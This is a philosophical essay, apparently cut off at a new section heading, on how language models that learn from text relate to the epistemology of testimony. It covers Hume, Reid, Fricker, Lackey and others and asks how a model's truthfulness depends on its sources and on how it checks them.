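# Truthfulness in AI systems that know the world only through what others have written

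## Text-trained models as systems that know by being told

Philosophers use "testimony" to mean any spoken or written statement that is offered as true and from which someone else can learn. A railway timetable is testimony, and so are a medical textbook, a text message about the weather and nearly all of an encyclopedia. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of what they can state about the world from such writing. How truthful a model can be therefore depends partly on how truthful and well informed the writers it learned from were, and partly on how it handles their errors, lies and contradictions.

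Two bodies of work bear on the problem. The first is the epistemology of testimony, in which philosophers since David Hume and Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century have argued over what entitles a hearer to believe a speaker. The second is experimental research on language models, most of it only a few years old.

### The birthday case

People know their own birthdays, though none of them remembers the day. Robin Hill, in *Communications of the ACM*, uses this example to show how readily we treat testimony as knowledge. We say we know the date because our parents told us, and we ordinarily ask for nothing more. Lipton (1998), in *The Epistemology of Testimony*, adds the identity of one's biological parents, the roundness of the earth and the fact that one thinks with one's brain. A birth certificate is also testimony, from a registrar who probably took someone's word too. On the standard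 view, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006), the chain must end in a speaker who knows the thing directly, for instance by perception. For a birthday, that speaker is someone who was present at the birth and knew the date.

A testimonial knower is a person or system whose knowledge of some matter comes only from testimony. Everyone is a testimonial knower about their own birth, but hardly anyone relies on testimony to know whether it is raining on them. A text-trained model is a testimonial knower about many more matters than a person is. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a human in the same position, who is about as pure a testimonial knower as one could describe. Izzy lives from birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, and his only contact with the world is a screen that displays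 text and sends his messages back. He gradually becomes, to all appearances, a competent user of it. Mandelkern and Linzen think his words refer to things outside the chamber, because the words reach him through a long chain of speakers who used them for those things.

Philosophers have not agreed on how much a statement must do to count as testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry, *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, sets out the main proposals. C. A. J. Coady's is strict: the statement must be evidence for what it states and come forward as such, the speaker must have the competence to make it truly, and it must address people who need evidence on an open question. A confident forum post by someone with no idea of the subject fails that test. Elizabeth Fricker puts no restriction on the subject or on what the speaker knows about it. Jennifer Lackey splits the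 notion in two, so that a communication can be testimony because the speaker reasonably means it to inform, or because a hearer reasonably takes it that way. For someone building a language model the broad definitions are the usable ones. Coady's would require sorting the competent writers from the incompetent before calling anything testimony, and that sorting is most of the work. (Whether a chatbot's own answer is testimony is a separate dispute, since some philosophers hold that only a conscious speaker can testify.)

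### How a model learns from text

A language model is a neural network, a large system of simple numerical units joined by connections. Each connection has a number called a weight, and the weights together store what the model has learned. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains how the weights get their values.

Software first cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network reads a run of tokens and computes a probability for every token that might come next:

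P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", a trained network puts most of the probability on "be". A loss function then measures how far the prediction fell short. The usual one is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token, so a confident wrong prediction produces a large loss. An optimization program slightly adjusts all the weights to reduce that loss, then moves on to the next stretch of text. This stage, called pretraining, runs over trillions of words from websites, books, articles and code.

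The formula for the loss has no term for truth. Suppose that a hundred training passages are identical up to the date of a painting, and that ninety then give 1503 and ten give 1802. The loss is lowest when the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to 1503 and 0.1 to 1802, whichever date is right. In real text the preceding words differ, and a network can learn that a museum catalogue and a joke site continue in different ways. But it directly learns only how each of them continues, so any connection between its predictions and the facts depends on the writers.

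Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but is not much use for anything else. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it on example conversations and then adjusting it to favor the kinds of answers that people ranked highest. This stage can introduce new claims. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced where models' statements about their own minds come from, and found that the standard denial of having a mind is almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the small, curated set of dialogues that developers add afterwards. So when a chatbot describes itself, it may be repeating a script that a company chose, rather than observing itself or drawing on the web at large.

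A model's weights have normally stopped changing by the time a user asks a question. The model answers using those weights and its context, which is the text of the question, the conversation so far, and any documents that a search tool has fetched. Testimony therefore enters through both training and context, and it works differently in each.

Training mixes the testimony of many writers together in a model's weights. Thousands of them contributed to what the model will state about the French Revolution, and no general label records who supplied what. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, argues that this kind of training should preserve broad patterns better than particulars. A text-only model can therefore handle a well-documented field competently while inventing the quotations, identifiers and author lists that a reader would use to check it. It also lacks information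 from after its training ended.

A document in the context keeps its exact wording, along with its author and date if someone supplies them, and can be as recent as this morning. But Reynolds notes that an out-of-date index can return a record of the wrong time, a cut in the middle of a document can deliver only half a record, and a search that matches wording rather than content can return a passage that merely resembles an answer. Users are also witnesses. If a user describes a rash or an engine noise, the model relies on what that user perceived, and nothing in the exchange will reveal a mistake to it. A user's correction can fix the rest of that conversation but doesn't change the weights, so the next conversation begins with the old error unless a separate memory carries the correction over.

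A model that looks something up therefore still relies on testimony, but from one identifiable source instead of many unidentified ones, which is often a considerable improvement.

### Truthfulness and honesty

Truthfulness means saying what is true and avoiding what is false. Honesty means saying only what one believes and not misleading others about one's grounds or confidence. The two usually go together in a witness who saw the event, but a speaker who knows about it only from being told can easily have one without the other.

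A woman whose parents wrote down the wrong birth date will give that date when asked her birthday. She is sincere and has the ordinary grounds for believing it, but what she says is false. The closest machine case is in a footnote to *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, by Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues. In March 2023, one of them asked Google Search and ChatGPT when Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa. Google answered 1503, and ChatGPT answered 1802. There is no reason to suspect deceit. It is harder to tell whether ChatGPT's answer was fully honest, because that depends on how strongly the model's weights favored 1802. If 1802 was barely more probable than a dozen other years, stating it flatly misled the user about the model's confidence, even with no intention to mislead.

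The opposite failure appears in *The Polite Liar* (2025), which considers a chatbot that announces "Your package arrives Tuesday" with no access to tracking data. If the package does arrive on Tuesday, the sentence was true, but the customer was still misled about what it was based on. A test that scores only whether answers are correct would mark this one correct.

Developers may be unable to train a model with poor sources to avoid falsehoods on some subjects, but the model can always avoid presenting its sources as better than they are.

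### Text that is not testimony, and conclusions nobody wrote

Much of a model's training text is not offered as true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets aside fictional, ironic, playful and figurative speech, and contrasts asserting something with asking it or supposing it for the sake of argument. Training text contains plenty of all these, and the next-token objective applies to them just as it does to a court record. A sentence in a detective novel about who lives on which London street has the same grammar as a directory entry. A lie, by contrast, is testimony, though false and insincere, because the liar offers it as true. Reynolds adds that dense propaganda can leave traces in a model as persistent as those left by a body of writing based on measurement. Propaganda has also been corrected, but to suit the audience or the party line rather than the facts.

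Readers can also draw conclusions from text that none of its writers stated. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* discusses Sanford Goldberg's example of a witness who reports seeing Jones at last night's party in a pink shirt. The hearer knows that Jones was out of town, so she decides that the witness mistook someone else for Jones, and believes only that somebody at the party wore pink. She gets a true belief from a false report. Combining reports can also produce new knowledge. If one researcher has found that a population rose in North America, another that it held steady in Central America, and a third that it fell in South America, someone who reads all three can know a fact about the Americas that none of the researchers knew.

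An experiment that Millière and Buckner describe best shows how far a network can take this. Researchers trained a small model, Othello-GPT, only on transcripts of moves in the board game Othello. The transcripts never describe the board, yet simple decoding programs could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When the researchers altered that activity to flip a square, the model's next moves became legal ones for the altered board. So the model had recovered the state of the board from the moves alone and used it in its predictions.

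Othello is an easy case, though, because the game is finite, its rules are fixed, and the list of moves completely determines the position. Reynolds observes that this last condition seldom holds outside games. Later studies also suggest that the network relies on many local, sometimes conflicting rules rather than a single consistent model of the board. Still, the experiment establishes that a model can learn things from text that the text never states. A pattern that runs through millions of documents, and that no writer had any motive to fake, may well be more reliable than any one sentence in them.

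### What a model can establish without taking anyone's word

Izzy has only his screen, but many models in use in 2026 have more. Reynolds proposes judging the model together with whatever tools, records, sensors and reviewers are connected for the task. He distinguishes two ways the facts can constrain an answer. An inherited constraint comes from corrections that other people made before training, by looking, measuring, arguing and revising, and that are reflected in the text. A live constraint, which text alone does not supply, requires a way for a new discrepancy to change the answer now.

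Computer-checked proof is currently the clearest way for a model to establish something without relying on what others have written. The model writes an argument in a formal language and a separate program accepts or rejects every step, so the result doesn't depend on any mathematician's reputation. Running code is similar: the model writes a function, executes it, reads the error and tries again. Images and sensors come nearer to ordinary perception. A picture supplied with a question gives the model access to its subject at the time of answering, whereas other people selected, framed and described the captioned pictures used in training. Even with these methods, the model usually still has to take something on trust.

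| Question | What the model can do itself | What it still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Is this theorem true? | Write a proof and run a proof checker | That the formal statement matches the question asked |
| Does this program work? | Run it against tests | That the tests cover what the user needs |
| What is in this photograph? | Examine the image | Where and when someone took it, and whether they altered it |
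| How warm is this room? | Read a connected sensor | The sensor's placement and calibration |
| Does this drug save lives? | Recheck the published arithmetic | That the trial happened as described |
| What did the minister say yesterday? | Find and compare reports | The reports |

The last two rows cover a very wide range of claims. History and news are almost entirely testimony. A reported measurement is also testimony, however good the instrument, because the model has only the report. Reynolds's example is the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead." It may come from a calibrated assay, with logs and standards that would expose a mistake, or from a text-only system that produced it because figures like that are common in lab reports. The sentence means the same in both cases, but only the assay could have been corrected by the actual amount of lead. Most of medicine is also testimony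 for a model, which can catch an impossible percentage in a paper but cannot examine the patients.

Training against automatic checkers, now a common part of post-training, improves what a model has inherited, since the corrections come from a proof checker or a test suite and not from a rater's approval. But the model loses access to the checker when training ends, and unless someone reconnects it, the model still knows these matters only by being told. In Reynolds's example, a model that has learned arithmetic from a checker still has no way to tell whether today's figure is right.

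He predicts from this that retrieval should help with recent and obscure facts but do little where the needed experiment has not been done, and that images should help with recognizing objects but not with calibrated measurement. These predictions are plausible, but he proposes them as tests of his scheme and does not report any results. The premise that a model knows the world only through others' writing is too strong for a 2026 system with tools. It remains close to right for questions about particular people, events and quantities that no connected instrument can observe. A human scholar also relies on others' writing for most of those questions, but can observe some things directly, while the model can do so only if someone has given it an instrument.

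### Library or librarian

A natural objection is that the term "testimonial knower" credits these models with too much, because a library is full of testimony and knows nothing. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues take roughly this view in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025). They think it is a mistake to treat large models primarily as intelligent agents, and class them with the technologies that let people use information others have accumulated. Farrell and Shalizi make the same case in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), comparing the models to libraries, languages, markets and bureaucracies.

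Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, name the view bibliotechnism and give it a better defense than it had before. Language models pose a problem for the view because, unlike photocopiers, they write new sentences. If a copy has meaning only because the original did, it is unclear where a new sentence gets its meaning.

Lederman and Mahowald answer with a toy program that takes a human sentence and swaps in a name drawn at random from its data. Given a line about Shakespeare's birth, it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564." The result is new and false but still meaningful, because its words and structure come from human use. If a program that drew single words at random happened to print a true sentence about Shakespeare, that would be like wind blowing sand into the shape of writing. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that real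 models resemble a much larger version of the name-swapper. Their output is intelligible because their training text is, and a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. But a false sentence can be as intelligible as a true one, so this defense explains how a library-like model can produce meaningful text without giving any assurance that the text is true.

The second half of the paper challenges the view. Asked to pick a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give true facts, GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died by execution in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had ever used it for him, so it cannot have inherited that reference from the training text. A defender of the library view has to find human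 intentions somewhere else. Lederman and Mahowald consider the people who ranked the model's answers, its designers, the user and the reader, and find difficulties with each. The user's intentions, for instance, could not explain the reference if a random process had generated the same request. They think the reader is the most promising candidate, but a reader would find the accidental writing in the sand just as intelligible.

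A simpler explanation would be that the model intended the name to refer to Robespierre. Interpretationists in the philosophy of mind hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions exactly when attributing them explains its behavior well. If they are right, the Marion Starlight example is evidence that models have such states. Lederman and Mahowald conclude only that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should raise their credence in model beliefs by some amount.

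Others concede even less. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) denies even the inherited meaning. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, considers it reasonable to say that a bare model encodes knowledge, but misleading to say that something so passive has beliefs. Millière and Buckner report that decoders trained to identify, from a model's internal activity, which statements it represents as true did worse than chance on the negations of those statements, so the method was not finding the model's beliefs, if the model has any. They also reject what they call the redescription fallacy, in which skeptics infer from the fact that pretraining rewards next-token prediction that prediction is all a trained model does.

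A survey by Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, shows how the professions divide.

| | Philosophers: yes | Philosophers: no | Computer scientists: yes | Computer scientists: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do language models know things now? | 11% | 54% | 34% | 31% |
| Could they in theory? | 24% | 33% | 55% | 21% |

The rest were undecided or thought the question unclear. About half of the 105 respondents were philosophers, so 11% of the philosophers is about six people, and they were judging the models of 2024. The more durable part of the paper explains why the answers differ. Fierro and colleagues apply several definitions of knowledge to one small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and one fact, that platypuses are mammals. The model affirmed the fact, but it also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not. Because these answers conflict, the model did not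 know the fact if knowledge is true belief that fits with everything else one believes. It did know the fact under the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, because it gave sound reasons when asked to explain step by step.

The definition that both professions liked best makes knowledge a true belief that comes from intellectual virtue, roughly from aiming at the truth. To test a model for it, Fierro and colleagues suggest tracing a statement to the training text that contains it, then checking whether the model distinguishes reliable training text from unreliable. A library can be good even if it holds both a good atlas and a bad one, but a good librarian must be able to tell them apart. Experiments can look for this ability in a model, though they can't look for the existence of beliefs.

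The dispute does affect what honesty means for models. If they have no beliefs, the half of the definition about saying what one does not believe cannot apply to them, but the half about grounds and confidence still can. *The Polite Liar* denies that models have beliefs but still assesses whether the force of an assertion matches the evidence available to the system. The customer waiting for the package was misled whether or not the model had beliefs.

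## Whether to believe text by default

Most claims a model reads come with no particular evidence for or against them, and its builders must decide how it should treat them. It can treat a claim as true until something counts against it, or leave the claim open until something counts in its favor. Hume and Reid disagreed about the same choice for human hearers. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, C. A. J. Coady gave the two positions their present names in 1973. Reductionism is the view that believing testimony is justified only by other grounds, such as having found speakers reliable. Non-reductionism is the view that one may believe testimony without such grounds, so long as there is no reason for doubt.

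Both sides had in mind a hearer with eyes and ears. Several of their arguments come out differently for a hearer without them.

### Earned trust and natural trust

Hume's *Of Miracles* (1748) is the classic statement of reductionism. Hume argues that reason alone can find no connection between a report and the fact reported. People rely on witnesses because they have usually found that the facts match the reports, and the strength of their belief should depend on that record. A hundred favorable cases leave the matter doubtful if there are fifty unfavorable ones, but come close to assurance if there is only one. Experience also teaches people to suspect witnesses who contradict one another, are few or of doubtful character, have a stake in the matter, or speak hesitantly or too vehemently.

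Thomas Reid thought that trust has to come before any such record. In a chapter from 1764, reprinted in *The Philosophy of Reid*, he says that people are naturally inclined both to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them. Even the greatest liars, he says, speak the truth a hundred times for each lie. He also says that small children believe everything they are told until they run into deceit. If belief in testimony came from reasoning and experience, he argues, children would be the hardest people to convince, because they have the least of both. He adds that without the natural inclination to believe, most people could not find reasons to believe a thousandth of what they hear.

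Neither the Humean nor Reid's account of why we may believe testimony fits a text-only model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks the Humean justification into perceiving that someone said something, remembering that earlier reports mostly turned out right, and inferring that this one is probably right too. A model can register the statement and draw the inference, but it has no memory of reports turning out right because it has only compared reports with other reports, never with facts. Reid's account depends on God or nature having matched the hearer's trust to the speaker's truthfulness. Pretraining does no such matching, since its loss has no term for truth. If an assistant tends to believe the documents it reads, that tendency comes from its training, and whether it is a good one depends on the documents.

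Hume describes an Indian prince who had never seen frost and refused to believe the first accounts of it. Hume thinks the prince reasoned justly, since it should take very strong testimony to establish something so unlike all his experience. A model whose training ended in spring is in a similar position when it reads about a surprising event from that summer. But the prince weighed testimony against his own years in a warm climate, while the model can only weigh new testimony against old testimony, which has no special authority just because it is stored in the weights. If the model treats its training text as experience in Hume's sense, it will reject true news for reasons that look impeccable.

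### What one hearer could ever confirm

Global reductionism, the most ambitious form of Hume's view, requires a hearer to have grounds, independent of testimony, for thinking that testimony in general is reliable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Coady objects that nobody could collect such grounds. To confirm that testimony about history, medicine and biology is mostly true, a person would have to check a great many facts in each field firsthand, and nobody has the time or the equipment. Asking other people for help doesn't solve the problem. If Bill confirms what Alice said, the hearer needs a reason to trust Bill, and if Carly vouches for Bill, the hearer needs a reason to trust Carly.

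Global reduction requires a hearer to justify trusting testimony in general from their own observations. Humans have too few observations to do this and a text-only model has none, so for the model it is impossible, not just impractical. Any support the model could offer for a museum catalogue, such as the museum's reputation or a favorable review, also comes from what somebody wrote.

Logic still gives it a little footing, because contradictory reports cannot all be true. Suppose that 100 articles address whether two countries signed a treaty in March, and that 70 say they did and 30 say they did not. At least 30 of the articles are wrong, and nobody had to look at the treaty to find that out. The share that are right is either 70% or 30%, and logic does not decide which. In general, if k of n sources affirm a claim and the rest deny it, the share that are right is either k/n or 1 − k/n.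 Disagreement therefore puts a ceiling on how reliable a group of sources can be on a question. Agreement removes the ceiling and the floor together, since a unanimous hundred are either all right or all wrong. (Under further assumptions about how sources err, statisticians can sometimes get more out of agreement than this.)

A model connected to a proof checker or a code interpreter can do better. It can formalize a lemma from a textbook and check it, or run an example from a software manual and compare the output with the manual's. In *Against Gullibility*, a defense of reductionism, Elizabeth Fricker (1994) points out that a hearer who has confirmed a claim independently is no longer learning it from testimony. But many such confirmations give the speaker a track record, which is a reason to believe the speaker's next claim. This is Hume's procedure, and a model with these tools can carry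 it out.

However, a source's record on one subject doesn't establish its reliability on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Fricker with the objection that testimony is not uniform, because people are very reliable about what music they like and much less so about politics. If all forty examples in a manual run, that is some reason to trust the manual about the programming language, but not about the history of the company that published it. Tools of this kind can give a model well-supported trust in sources on mathematics and software, but they don't help it judge sources on birthdays, battles or drug trials.

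### Checking the particular speaker

Fricker agrees that global reduction looks hopeless, and doesn't think anyone needs it. Her local reductionism asks only whether a hearer can have independent evidence that this speaker is trustworthy about this statement on this occasion. She is answering an argument that runs as follows:

1. People often gain knowledge from testimony.
2. Hearers cannot, in general, confirm independently that a speaker is trustworthy.
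3. So testimony can give knowledge only if hearers have a right to presume that speakers are trustworthy.
4. So hearers have that right.

She accepts that people gain knowledge from testimony, but holds that they can confirm whether a speaker is trustworthy. Any competent speaker of a language knows a great deal about how assertions can turn out false, and can often find out whether a particular one is. She calls the supposed right to presume trustworthiness "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating".

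For a text-only model, however, the premise that Fricker rejects is nearly true. Such a model has learned how assertions go wrong from thousands of accounts of lying, error and exaggeration, but all of those accounts are testimony too. Her reply to the argument therefore mostly fails in this case. Either the model has a right to presume that what it reads is true, or it gains no knowledge from text at all. Fricker holds that a knower must be able to defend a belief appropriately, so she would presumably choose the second. That may be right about knowledge, but a developer still has to decide what the model should do when someone asks for the date of a battle.

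Her account of how to check a speaker is more useful for that. *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (DuVall, 2026) summarizes it as the view that a speaker is trustworthy on an occasion if she is sincere and competent about the matter, and that the hearer judges this by looking for the best explanation of why she said it. If a friend reports flying saucers, for example, the hearer considers whether the friend is joking, unwell or right. A model can try to do the same with a text. It can recognize, for instance, that a company has an obvious reason to call its product safe in a press release, whether or not the product is safe. How well the model does this depends on what it has absorbed about why people write things, and a text-only model has learned that second-hand too.

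Fricker also requires the evidence for trusting a speaker to be independent of the claim in question. Someone who already knows a fact gets no further support for it by noting that a speaker stated it correctly. Software could easily violate this requirement. For example, a model might rate a website as reliable because its pages match the answers the model would already give, and then cite the website in support of those same answers. The citation would look like a second source but provide no further support.

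### Infants, who also trust before they can check

Small children are a standing problem for reductionists, because a three-year-old learns a great deal from her parents but has not lived long enough to confirm that they are usually right. Fricker concedes that trust without checking is essential to how an infant acquires a language and a picture of the world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she later suggested that adults need positive reasons to believe a speaker but children who are still developing do not.

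Pretraining is like childhood up to a point, which might seem to justify giving a model the same exemption. A model has to absorb an enormous amount of text before it can represent a claim well enough to doubt it, much as human reason, in Reid's image, must be "carried in arms" before it can walk.

Infants believe what they are told, but they begin checking it almost at once. A child who hears that the stove is hot, or that her grandmother is in the kitchen, soon finds out whether it is true. Reid says that children's credulity has no limit until they meet with falsehood, and recognizing a falsehood takes some access to the facts. A text-only model encounters contradictions, which show only that somebody is wrong. The infant also learns from a few people who share her home and mostly wish her well, whereas the model may learn from strangers across the whole internet.

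The infant case therefore supports early trust when someone responsible has chosen the informants and checking starts soon afterwards. Developers can choose the informants when they assemble training text. To start the checking, they have to connect the model to tools or train it on questions with verified answers.

### Accepting whatever is intelligible

Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, reconstructs Tyler Burge's case for the Acceptance Principle, one of the boldest modern forms of non-reductionism. Under this principle, a person may accept anything intelligible that is presented as true, unless there are stronger reasons against it. Burge argues that an intelligible assertion is a sign of a rational source, because producing one takes beliefs, intentions and reasons. A rational source is a sign of truth, because a being that reasons well will have mostly true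 beliefs and won't make assertions about matters it knows nothing about. An intelligible assertion is therefore a sign of truth. The argument does not refer to what the hearer has observed, so it might seem well suited to a text-only model.

An obvious objection is that rational people lie when it pays. Burge replies that one function of reason is to present the truth, regardless of the speaker's private interests. Someone who lies for gain is rational in one respect but falls short in another, and a hearer who sees no sign of special interests may presume that the speaker is not falling short. Graham doubts that having a function guarantees performing it reliably, since the function of sperm is to fertilize eggs and hardly any do. Graham also notes that people learned much of what they tell one another by perception, and that Burge stopped holding that perception must be reliable. If perception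 need not be reliable, it is hard to see why testimony must be. In *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori* (2018), Graham reports that by 2011 Burge had also dropped the claim that some beliefs based on testimony are warranted without any help from the senses, but still held that the general reliability of testimony has its basis in reason.

For a model that reads the web in 2026, the weak step in Burge's argument is the inference that intelligible text comes from a rational source. It used to take a person to write a fluent paragraph about a lead assay or a parcel delivery. Programs now produce such paragraphs in bulk, sometimes about assays and deliveries that never happened, and philosophers dispute whether those programs have beliefs or reasons. Burge's principle also covers only what someone presents as true, so a model has to recognize which sentences belong to novels and jokes before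 it can apply the principle.

Burge's conclusion would also be less useful to a developer than it seems, because a hearer can be entitled to believe something false. Burge ties this entitlement to reliability in normal conditions, roughly those in which the hearer's ability to understand speech developed. Graham explains that the entitlement survives when conditions become abnormal and the hearer cannot notice. For example, a woman whose informants have all become habitual liars is still entitled to believe them until she has some reason to suspect it. She may well be reasonable to believe them, but the user of a model wants to know whether its answer is true.

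### When reasons for doubt go unnoticed

All non-reductionists make an exception to default trust when there is a reason for doubt, but this protects only a hearer who would notice the reason. Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson therefore argue that a non-reductionist can require hearers to stay alert to signs of untrustworthiness. Fricker has replied, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that their remaining disagreement is mostly about whether such a demanding view should still be called non-reductionist.

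An example of Jennifer Lackey's, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows why alertness matters even when the speaker is right. Quinn is infatuated with Kevin and believes anything he says. Kevin truthfully tells him that he is moving to Brooklyn. Quinn now has a true belief from a well-informed speaker, but he would have believed it in the face of any amount of contrary evidence, and so, critics argue, he doesn't know it. A model that accepts every document in its context is in Quinn's position. (How often current models do notice a reason for doubt is a matter for experiment.)

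Michaelian (*In defence of gullibility*, 2010) uses research on lie detection to argue that hearers who monitor speakers for trustworthiness form beliefs no more reliable than those of hearers who trust blindly. Other philosophers and psychologists interpret the evidence differently. If Michaelian is right, trust works in everyday life mainly because most of what people say is true, and hearers' ability to detect lies contributes little.

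Some arithmetic shows how the quality of the sources and the quality of the checking combine. Let r be the share of true claims among those a hearer meets, a the probability that the hearer accepts a true claim, and b the probability that the hearer accepts a false one. Among the claims that the hearer accepts, the share that are true is

ra / (ra + (1 − r)b)

When a equals b, this equals r, so checking has achieved nothing except discarding some truths. The figures in the table are invented, and a is fixed at 0.95.

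| Share of claims met that are true | Accuracy if the hearer accepts 80% of false claims | Accuracy if the hearer accepts 20% of false claims |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 83% |
| 90% | 91% | 98% |

On these figures, a careless reader of good sources does better than a fairly careful reader of bad ones. But an exceptionally sharp reader who accepted only 5% of false claims would reach 95% even with the bad sources.

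The formula optimistically treats r as fixed. Once people learn what a model will accept, anyone who wants a falsehood repeated has a reason to write it where the model will read it. A policy of default acceptance that works for the melting points of metals may therefore fail for product reviews, even if both kinds of claim were equally accurate when the developer measured them.

### Whether the source's beliefs matter

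In *Learning from Words* (2008), Lackey rejects both reductionism and non-reductionism. She argues that the hearer needs some positive reason to rely on the speaker, though only enough to keep the reliance from being irrational, and that the speaker must in fact be reliable. Her example against default trust is a notebook that visitors from another planet drop in front of a passer-by. It appears to be in English and reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. The reader has no reason to doubt it, but also no reason to think that these beings use English words as people do or write such things sincerely. A text-only model is better placed with human writing, because it has seen a vast amount of it and can learn how a diary differs from a novel. What it has learned may satisfy Lackey's condition on hearers, but the model cannot make its sources reliable, so it depends on whoever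 selects them to meet her condition on speakers.

Lackey also asks what makes a speaker reliable. In one example, Stella, a creationist, correctly teaches fourth-graders from the textbook that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. She doesn't believe it, so she doesn't know it, yet her pupils seem to come to know it from her. In another, Bertha, a consistent liar, has brain lesions that make her both misperceive wild animals and lie about them, and the errors cancel out. When she sees a deer, she takes it for a horse and, meaning to deceive, says that she saw a deer. Her statements are nearly always true, though she believes none of them. Lackey concludes that hearers learn from a speaker's words, so the speaker's statements must be reliable even if her beliefs aren't.

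This is convenient for anyone assessing text, because they can't observe a writer's beliefs but can, at least in principle, check a sample of the writer's statements. It also covers text written by programs that may have no beliefs. A blog essay by rodney, *sotto voce*, considers treating AI output as a more sophisticated Bertha, acceptable in whatever areas it proves accurate, though rodney worries that this stretches Lackey's cases too far. DuVall is stricter, arguing that a language model can count as a credible expert in limited circumstances, but that none of the main theories allows a person to believe one merely because it says so.

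A source's beliefs still help predict what it will get right next. Bertha's accuracy depends on two lesions, and if one of them healed, her reports would suddenly be wrong. Stella is as reliable as her textbook while she sticks to it, but a pupil who asks about something the book leaves out may get her own opinion in the same tone of voice. A model that extends trust from checked statements to unchecked ones needs some idea of why the source was right before, and the writer's beliefs and motives are often a large part of the reason.

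### Overhearing

All of these views treat a statement as something a hearer weighs, but Richard Moran thinks this misses what is special about being told. In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), he separates believing a speaker from believing a statement. A person who openly tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth, and this assurance gives the listener a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a fingerprint in an ice cream shop, which is evidence that someone was there even if they left it by accident, whereas an assurance must be given intentionally.

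Edward Hinchman, in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, likewise distinguishes telling a person something from merely asserting it in that person's presence. Someone who merely hears the assertion remains responsible for any belief they form from it. McMyler (2013), in *The epistemic significance of address*, argues that the people a speaker addresses may pass the responsibility for justifying the belief back to the speaker, but bystanders may not.

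Nearly all of a model's training text, including letters, forum replies and nursing textbooks, was written for other readers. Even if a published book addresses anyone who picks it up, its author was probably not giving assurances to a model in training. On the assurance view, the model can therefore treat this text only as evidence, and, as Hume argued, it needs independent grounds for relying on that evidence. Users are an exception because they do address the model. If the assurance view ranked sources by accuracy, it would rank a user's remark about the French Revolution above an encyclopedia entry. Users are the better source on matters such as their own allergies, but not on most other topics.

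Lackey replies to the assurance view with a story about an eavesdropper. A friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears. She is as good a judge of testimony as you are and knows just as much about your friend, so it is hard to see why your belief would be better than hers. This seems right as far as truthfulness goes, since the fact that your friend was talking to you doesn't make the shop any more likely to be open.

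An overhearer lacks some practical advantages that an addressee has. An addressee can ask what the speaker meant, and speakers fit what they say to what their addressee already knows. An email telling a neighbor that the road closes at six can leave out which road and which day because the neighbor already knows. McMyler's point about responsibility also has some force when the model answers a question, since the model is then telling a user something. The writer of the original sentence gave no assurance to the model or the user, so if the claim is wrong, the model's having read it does not shift the responsibility to that writer.

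### Who should do the checking

A developer can vet sources before the model reads them, leave the vetting to the model, or divide the work. The great advantage of vetting by the developer is that its staff can observe the world, which a text-only model cannot do. They can visit the archive, repeat a measurement, or compare last year's forecasts with what happened. Good vetting also raises the share of true claims that every later answer draws on. And if Lackey is right that justification depends partly on the speaker's actual reliability, a model benefits from well-chosen sources even when it does not know that someone chose them.

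But a corpus of trillions of words is so large that the developer has to vet whole websites and publishers at a time, even though a source's reliability varies by subject. Coady's objection also applies to the developer's staff, who learned most of what they know about history and medicine from other people. Their choices can be mistaken or self-serving, and a model that does no checking of its own will inherit the mistakes without any sign that it has. The developer also can't vet documents that users paste in later.

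The model, by contrast, has that document in front of it, and perhaps several rival reports. Fricker wants hearers to judge from this position, one statement and one occasion at a time. If the model has an interpreter or a proof checker, it can sometimes settle whether a statement is true. But without such tools, its standards for judging text come from text, so a falsehood that appears throughout most of the corpus will also have shaped what it treats as a reasonable source.

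It is better to do both, because the two kinds of checking tend to fail on different claims. A developer who approves a generally good website will miss the one bad page on it, which the model may catch because it conflicts with everything else. The model will miss an error that all its sources share, but someone who can go and look may catch it. *Refining Reid's principle of credulity* describes a similar arrangement in people, who accept assertions by default and gradually learn what should override that default. A model could accept by default what a vetted source says on the subjects the vetting covered, unless it notices signs of trouble it has learned to recognize. For other subjects and unvetted sources, it could treat a claim as evidence that someone said something, and look for support before stating it as fact.

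For that to work, the model has to know which sources the developer vetted and for what. If the developer only filters the corpus before training, the average quality rises, but individual sentences aren't marked as vetted. The model can then distinguish a pharmacopoeia from a forum post only by writing style, which anyone can learn to imitate.

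## Judging how reliable sources are when none can be checked directly

A model that cannot observe the world can still take into account who says what, who agrees with whom, and how plausible each claim was beforehand. The conclusions this evidence supports depend mainly on source reliability, r, which is the probability that what a source says on a given kind of question is true.

### What one report is worth

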